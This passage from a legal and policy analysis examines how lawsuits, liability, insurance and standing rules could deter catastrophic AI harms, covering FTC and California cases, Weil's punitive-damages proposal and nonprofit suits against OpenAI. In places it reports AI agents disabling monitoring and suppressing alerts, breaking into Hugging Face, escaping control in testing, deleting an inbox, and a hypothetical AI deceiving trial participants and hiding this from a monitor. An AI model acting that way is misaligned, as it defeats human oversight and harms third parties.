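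Keeping every conversation would create other dangers. An archive of private conversations would attract thieves, and many users have innocent reasons to discuss viruses or computer security. A company that promised to delete conversations and secretly kept them would also risk a deception case. Companies can face contradictory demands in cases unrelated to terrorism too. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments.

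Legislators could reduce the conflict by specifying which signs of serious misuse a company may keep, how long it may keep them, and who may look at them. For example, a company could keep a short record that an account had asked about dangerous pathogens while deleting the account's other conversations.

### Why companies might say less

Deception law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but they can protect themselves by promising less. Their voluntary disclosures can also be used against them. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The complaint also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

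Other developers need to know about failures like these so that they can check their own tests, as Anthropic did after the July attack. But a lawyer who had read California's complaint could reasonably advise a company to describe the next failure in less detail, or not at all. SB 53 requires some disclosure from large developers, but much of the most useful information about the attack was disclosed voluntarily.

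Outside evaluators could become more cautious too. The FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, and 杨 reports that the investigation also covers METR. A small nonprofit that investigates a developer's failure for free could end up with a large legal bill.

There is no clear evidence yet that any company has published less because of these cases. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the penalties for failures that a company reports promptly, as aviation regulators do for pilots' unintentional mistakes. They would still need to let authorities punish a company that lied or ignored a known danger.

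### Politics and the "moat"

The FTC's priorities can change quickly. In April 2026 its chairman, Ferguson, told a Senate committee that the agency shouldn't "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). A few months later he was investigating the leading developers.

FTC orders can be temporary. The agency had accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of helping people produce fake reviews, but in December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against the company to comply with President Trump's AI plan. A future chairman could drop a frontier safety case in the same way.

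The FTC is investigating the safety of frontier models, but it is also using consumer law to challenge a state's protection against a present harm. It has proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI, which it says will advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in the technology. The agency argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI Act, a law against biased automated decisions, where the two conflict. *Public Comment re*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the FTC is stretching its power over deception so far that it could become an "arbiter of truth".

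Ferguson also says AI firms are trying to panic Americans so that politicians will build a regulatory "moat" of rules that the leaders can afford and smaller competitors can't. In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for antitrust permission so that competing developers could coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

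The charge deserves serious consideration because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for lawyers, auditors and monitoring that would ruin a start-up, and an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies. But legislators can design rules to limit this, as California did by applying SB 53's heaviest duties only to large developers. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it benefits. Ferguson's own investigators are now asking OpenAI and Anthropic for records of security incidents, which are better evidence of the danger than either company's motives.

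## Does liability deter catastrophic accidents?

People injured by an AI product, or the families of those killed, can sue the company for compensation without waiting for the FTC or an attorney general to act. The prospect of paying should make companies more careful, and there is some evidence that it does when they can afford to compensate for the injuries. But a catastrophe could cost ten times what the AI's developer is worth, and most of that cost would fall on other people.

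### Three ways to make a company pay

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a careful company takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Copying competitors is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand had found a tug owner at fault for the loss of barges in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, although most tug owners didn't supply them. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts still consider what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so a voluntary AI safety standard can become evidence against a developer that ignores it.

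Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. This rule applies mainly to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he thinks frontier AI is similar.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. A victim might argue that the design was unsafe or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. According to Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside these rules.

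### A disaster too large to pay for

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces two risks this year and could remove each with a precaution.

| | Ordinary accident | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm | $50 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Most the developer can pay | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Expected payment | $500,000 | $100 million |
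| Cost of the precaution | $200,000 | $300 million |
| Worth it for society? | Yes | Yes |
| Worth it for the developer? | Yes | No |

The threat of a lawsuit works for the ordinary accident, because the developer spends $200,000 to avoid an expected payment of $500,000. To guard against the disaster, it would have to spend $300 million, but its expected payment is at most $100 million because a court can't collect more than the developer has. A developer that cares only about money therefore skips the precaution, although the precaution would save society an average of $1 billion and skipping it is plainly negligent by Hand's test.

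Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Harm beyond $100 billion costs it nothing extra, so the company also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. An emergency plan that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $800 million on average but would save the developer nothing.

The precaution would pay for itself if the developer had $300 billion to lose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, so liability should influence Google more than a smaller rival. But much of an AI company's value comes from profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster could destroy that value before any victim could claim it.

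Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO defend its Fukushima nuclear plant against a large tsunami before the 2011 accident, although its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that one could reach more than 15 metres at the site. Japanese law made the company strictly liable without any limit, but required it to have only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, and TEPCO could pay only because the government provided the money.

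Liability depends on working courts as well as money, and the courts might not survive the worst disasters. After a smaller disaster, victims would have to prove that the model contributed to their injuries, which would be hard if the attacker had also used textbooks and had years of training. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), points out that courts don't always need to understand a system's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This reasoning would help victims of an agent that broke into a hospital's network, but it wouldn't show whether a terrorist could have made a virus without a chatbot's help.

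Courts would also have no close precedent for the first AI disaster. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few cases establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. If a company's lawyers can't predict how much it would have to pay, the company can easily underestimate the amount.

### What the chatbot suits have produced

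In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

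In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

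The Raines are still waiting for a verdict. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge. A later order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit in the coordinated group. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. Plaintiffs keep filing new suits, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints in one week of October, besides those from state attorneys general.

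The companies changed their products before any verdict. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the week Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and said it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering.

Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the companies, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. But the timing suggests that the prospect of having to pay can lead companies to change a product before any court orders them to. These cases were well suited to deterrence because the injuries kept happening, the victims were known and the companies could afford to pay. None of the changes makes it harder to get a model's help with a weapon.

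### From one victim to thousands

Victims of a catastrophe could use the Garcia ruling to argue that a frontier model is a product with a defective design. They could also cite evidence from the chatbot suits that safeguards weaken in long conversations, if the same weakness had let an attacker get help from the model. But a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves three problems unresolved.

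If the harm came from information, the developer could argue that product liability doesn't apply. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, and rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A developer whose chatbot had explained how to grow a virus would cite that case. The virus's victims would reply that they were suing over the failed safeguards, which are part of the chatbot's design.

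The developer could also blame the criminal. OpenAI faces a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Of the current suits, this one most resembles a catastrophe caused by misuse.

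Courts have decided older cases of this kind both ways. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies that made the type of fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. It ruled that the companies had no duty to prevent terrorists from turning a useful product into a bomb. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines for poor security and Boeing for cockpit doors that hijackers could get through. The judge considered it foreseeable that hijackers might crash a plane.

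Frontier developers may be in a position closer to Boeing's than to the fertiliser companies', because their safety frameworks describe the misuse they fear. A company that has tested whether its model helps novices make biological weapons can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The third problem is that a dangerous model may not be for sale. Product liability might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of it. Negligence would fit better, because it concerns how a company behaves and doesn't require a sale.

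Even if courts set a good precedent on liability, lawmakers might override it after a disaster. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a law that capped the airlines' liability at their insurance coverage and created a public fund for victims. An AI developer that expects similar protection has less reason to take care.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes addressing the judgment-proof problem with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a model causes a small harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk while it still has the money.

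In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from both the staff and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Each participant would receive an equal share of that amount, $20 million, in punitive damages as well as compensation.

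A $2 billion award may still be too low to deter fully. If a deployment with $2 billion of expected harm had only a 10% chance of producing a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million. A court would have to award $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm, and companies might be unable to pay that much.

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the idea because it did limited damage but suggested a much larger danger. A court would have to estimate how likely similar agents were to cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates would differ by large factors. Weil replies that a regulator choosing safety rules has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair point, but a jury awarding damages needs a figure for the risk, while a regulator can choose a sensible precaution without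 one.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but a state legislature can't override a constitutional limit.

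*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that punitive damages would work even if courts allowed them. Small harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and developers would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix. They might also fix the wrong thing, for example by stopping their agents from attacking anyone likely to sue while doing little about the agents' tendency to deceive monitors. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would base punitive damages largely on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk.

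*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) acknowledges that some catastrophes may come without any near miss. Developers might also move abroad, and governments that run AI projects could be immune from lawsuits or indifferent to them. Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect for any court to impose liability. For example, a company might publish research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading company might then rush and cause an accident.

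### Is strict liability better than negligence?

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it gives companies a stronger reason to look for new safety methods. A negligence rule requires only precautions that a court would consider reasonable, which usually means established ones, and no established method makes a very capable model reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident, even if it took those precautions.

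In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. They see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil answers that strict liability should discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that subsidies are a better way to support useful research than letting companies pass their risks to other people.

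The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). Strict liability can greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury, and he argues that it leaves them worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the increase. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, which health and disability insurance already cover reasonably well. It is weaker for a pandemic, because no payment could make up for most of the harm and prevention is worth far more.

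Like disclosure rules, liability can discourage testing, because victims can use results that reveal a danger as evidence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover AI's risks, and calls tort law "actively perverse" in some respects. He wants government experts or neutral outsiders to investigate the risks before an accident.

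### What insurers will cover

Weil's proposal would require developers to carry more insurance for models that could be more dangerous. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to cover the risk. Because the insurer would lose money in an accident, it would have a reason to check the developer's precautions and charge more if they were poor. The developer would therefore pay for the risk up front, even if it doubted that a disaster would happen.

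A similar policy has worked for smaller dangers. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state required them to provide a financial guarantee for cleaning up their wells. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and environmental damage fell sharply. However, the state knew roughly what a leaking well costs to repair.

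Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has reached the limit.

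The cap means the scheme does little to deter the largest disasters. If an AI industry with the same cap faced a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, it would expect to pay only $16 million. But sharing the cost gives each nuclear company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect insurance premiums.

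*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would adapt this model to AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was careless, up to a cap well above what it could pay from its own funds. It would also have to carry insurance. Weil objects to the cap, arguing that one is tolerable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but that nobody yet knows how to do this for frontier models. He wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst cases.

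Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. According to the newsletter *The coverage gap*, large insurers think they have too little data and fear that many customers could make claims at once. A flaw in one popular model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Specialist insurers are more willing to sell narrow cover to companies with good controls.

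Establishing what happened is also difficult. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

Insurance for AI harms is still available, but the amounts are small compared with a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. A $300 million policy would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

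Insurers can't price catastrophic AI risks, so a law that made insurance compulsory today might stop frontier companies from deploying models at all, unless their investors could cover the risk or the government stepped in. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. Developers would then have a reason to reduce that risk before any accident. But officials would have to estimate the same risks that insurers can't, and a government couldn't pay for a disaster that destroyed it.

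### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to show that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them, and it can order the company to disclose evidence. Countries can also no longer cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The 1985 directive allowed caps as low as €70 million.

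These changes would help people injured in a catastrophe, but the directive has gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't. It probably doesn't cover a model that a developer only tests internally. In most cases, a company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence suits a developer whose model had an unexpected ability. The directive also doesn't require insurance, so a company without enough assets to cover the damages still couldn't pay them.

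A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims that require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, partly so that courts could presume a link between a company's breach of duty and the harm an AI system caused. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as those by businesses, still depend largely on each country's law.

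### More liability, or less?

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective. Legal experts, however, doubt that it is strong enough for rogue AI agents.

Several proposals in Congress would strengthen it:

- The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
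- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

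Senate leaders are also negotiating a bill that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would reportedly let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking models would address the judgment-proof problem better than any of the three bills, because the government would act before the harm. But the draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

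A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier developers as the manufacturers of their models. It would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to the businesses it supplies.

Other proposals would reduce liability. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. Developers would then no longer face the threat of paying damages if someone used their model to help carry out a biological attack, one of the most direct routes to catastrophe.

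*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits could be a good trade for catastrophes. In the $1 trillion example, the developer's expected loss from a lawsuit is at most $100 million, which is too little to make it spend $300 million on safety. A certificate that required the precaution would achieve more. But the developer would also be protected from suits over smaller misuse, where liability is more likely to make it take precautions. A legislature could limit the protection to catastrophes, but their victims would still lose any claim to the developer's $100 billion.

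## Who can sue when no one in particular has been harmed?

A court normally awards damages only to someone who has been hurt and can prove it. In most private law, a person asks for a remedy after somebody violates their rights. Requiring an injury keeps courts from settling political arguments between people with nothing at stake, but it makes lawsuits a poor way to prevent catastrophes, which are best stopped before anybody is hurt.

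A claimant can be missing for several reasons:

- **The harm is only a risk.** A developer guards a dangerous model badly, but nobody has stolen it yet.
- **The harm is spread thinly.** Automated propaganda makes elections slightly less trustworthy for everyone, but no single voter loses enough to sue.
- **The victims are not yet born.** If people permanently lost control of AI, most of those affected might be born later.

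### Harm to a person, a group or a society

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). If face-recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong man, he suffers individual harm. If the software makes more mistakes about people with dark skin, that group suffers collective harm, which is the sum of the harms to its members. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and it can be serious even if no individual has a good claim.

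Smuha argues that individual rights protect these shared interests badly. People may not know that an AI system affected them, each person's loss may be too small for a court to consider, and a court that looks only at the claimant's interests will overlook society's. Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which often gives the public rights to obtain information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court.

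Smuha's argument fits Kasirzadeh's gradual, accumulative risks well but a sudden attack less well, since a man-made epidemic would leave thousands of people with obvious individual injuries. The difficulty in that case is finding someone who can sue before the epidemic.

### When does a risk count as an injury?

American federal courts hear a case only if the claimant has standing, the legal right to bring it. The claimant must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts, and some had paid to travel and talk in person instead.

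The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative danger. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later cases have treated this as an alternative test.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that wrongly marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The class of claimants had 8,185 members, but the agency had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. The Court let only those 1,853 claim damages for the false alerts. It compared the other members' alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

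But the Court also said that a person exposed to a risk may seek an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". In principle, then, someone could sue to stop dangerous AI development, but they would have to show that a disaster was likely enough and would come soon enough.

This test can favour a small danger over a much larger one. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule allowing use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person roughly a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer, so about 2.5 of the group's nearly 500,000 members would be expected to develop it. If the cases were independent, there was about a 92% chance that at least one member would.

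Suppose instead that a developer creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill all 500,000 members. The expected number of deaths is 500, 200 times the expected number of cancers. But there is a 99.9% chance that no member will be hurt. A court that asks whether any member will probably suffer an injury would hear the cancer case and reject the disaster case.

An early attempt to stop an AI company failed for lack of standing. Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. According to Midpage's case summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the plaintiff argued that expertise in AI safety gave Hunt a personal stake. In September 2025 the court rejected that argument, citing *Clapper* among other cases, but let Hunt revise four of the five claims, including one for public nuisance.

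### The suit over Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that the company had not sued. Its chief executive had instead asked OpenAI for money and for full records of the agents' actions. A victim may prefer to negotiate, even if the public would benefit from a ruling.

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes LASST as the first nonprofit to specialise in lawsuits for safe AI development. Hugging Face is not a party to the case.

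LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which bans knowingly entering a computer system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also accuses the company of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". The computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of a system sue. LASST is neither, so it relies on the state's unfair competition law, which lets a private claimant challenge a business practice for breaking another law.

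The unfair competition law also covers unfair practices that are not otherwise illegal. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. Lotz notes that the complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence.

OpenAI might argue in its defence that its agents acted on their own. LASST counters with AB 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

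This helps LASST less than it might seem to, because section 1714.46 leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The section also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could say that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. The computer-crime law still requires knowledge. LASST alleges that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. Section 1714.46 doesn't settle whether the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, so the court may have to decide.

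LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through agents, and to ban unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST isn't asking for damages. Private claimants can't get damages under the unfair competition law anyway.

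An order could matter more than a payment, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the industry to change how they develop models. But the word "knowingly" could weaken the main ban. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and if that happened again, it could say it had not knowingly broken the order. As with an FTC order, specific precautions would be easier to enforce.

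### Dozens of hours of work

LASST first has to show that it can sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring a case under California's unfair competition law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and voters changed the law to require that private claimants have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

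According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the attack to regulators, civil society groups and the public, and that it gave three briefings. Sunil (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face* that, according to the complaint, the group "suffered harm" as a result.

This argument would face serious trouble in a federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court said an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. But the federal rule doesn't bind state courts, and California's rule is more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. California's Supreme Court held that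 this staff time could count as lost money or property. The group needed an existing mission that the policy threatened, and the staff time had to be separate from preparing the lawsuit.

AI agents that break into other companies plausibly threaten LASST's existing mission. LASST may find it harder to separate its other costs from those of the lawsuit, because its main work is litigation. A briefing for regulators in August looks like public education, but OpenAI could call it preparation for the suit that LASST filed in September. LASST's records of what its staff did, and when, could therefore matter as much as the records of the attack.

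OpenAI told ABC News that the attack was serious and that it had taken steps in response, but called the suit "completely without merit". The court doesn't appear to have ruled on standing or on any of the claims yet.

### Asking a judge to freeze development

Six weeks later, LASST helped bring a much broader suit. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The nonprofits want the court to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include building artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

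Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the developers' own warnings as evidence. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they are weak evidence of an imminent injury because general estimates about the future don't specify which model will cause a disaster, when, or how. The complaint is stronger where it cites recent incidents, such as agents reaching an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Those incidents more easily support an order to improve control of agents than an order to stop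 building advanced models. Unlike LASST's first suit, this one would also require a judge to define terms that researchers still dispute, including "artificial general intelligence".

### Who can act instead?

Legislators can avoid the need for an injured individual by giving the claim to someone else. The table compares several ways of doing this.

| Route | Who can use it | Must someone already be injured? | Main gap for frontier models |
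|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties | California's attorney general | Not for a broken safety plan | One office decides whether to act |
| Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Anyone who suspects a breach | No | A complaint doesn't guarantee a decision |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | A person whom certain AI-assisted decisions significantly affect | The person must believe the decision harmed their health, safety or rights | Catastrophes don't come from decisions about one person |
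| EU representative action | Approved consumer groups and public bodies | Not for an order to stop | It protects consumers, not everyone |
| Public nuisance | Public officials, and private people with a special injury | Not always | A judge must decide how much danger is too much |

SB 53 avoids the standing problem because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its safety plan, even if nobody got hurt. But nobody else can collect that penalty if the attorney general does nothing. A nonprofit might argue that breaking SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice and ask for a court order under the unfair competition law. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 allows this, and the nonprofit would still have to show its own loss.

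Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. Under European privacy law, a person whose complaint is ignored for three months can take the regulator to court, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Article 85 also mainly concerns AI systems. For general-purpose models, only businesses that build on them have a formal right under the Act to complain to the AI Office.

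Article 86 is narrower. It lets a person refused a loan ask the lender to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in the decision. The answer may reveal discrimination, but it wouldn't show whether a model can help make a weapon.

Representative actions are more promising. A 2020 EU directive lets an approved consumer group ask a court to stop a breach that "may harm" consumers' collective interests. The group doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless, and the AI Act is among the laws it can enforce this way. A group could therefore sue over a chatbot with inadequate safeguards before a disaster happens. Such actions are less useful against a model that a developer only tests internally, because it has no consumers and the Act may not apply.

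An American class action combines the claims of many people, but under *TransUnion* each of them still needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court.

### Danger as a public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with something a whole community shares, such as clean air or safe roads. An official can sue to end one without naming a victim, so this type of claim is useful for California Attorney General Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI. In California, a private person can bring such a claim only if the nuisance caused them a different kind of harm than it caused the general public.

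Courts can sometimes act before damage happens. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an old coal mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground could sink, releasing chemicals or causing an explosion. The court thought serious harm was highly probable and saw no reason to wait for it. One judge added that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe, which is the rule a suit about catastrophic AI risk would need.

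Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could treat these near misses as evidence of a continuing danger, so Bonta doesn't have to rely on prediction alone. But judges disagree about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to replace the regulation of products.

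### What climate cases can and can't offer

Climate lawsuits have already tested claims about harm that is uncertain, affects nearly everyone and will fall heavily on later generations. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, whose age makes heatwaves especially dangerous for them, argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. Four members also brought individual claims.

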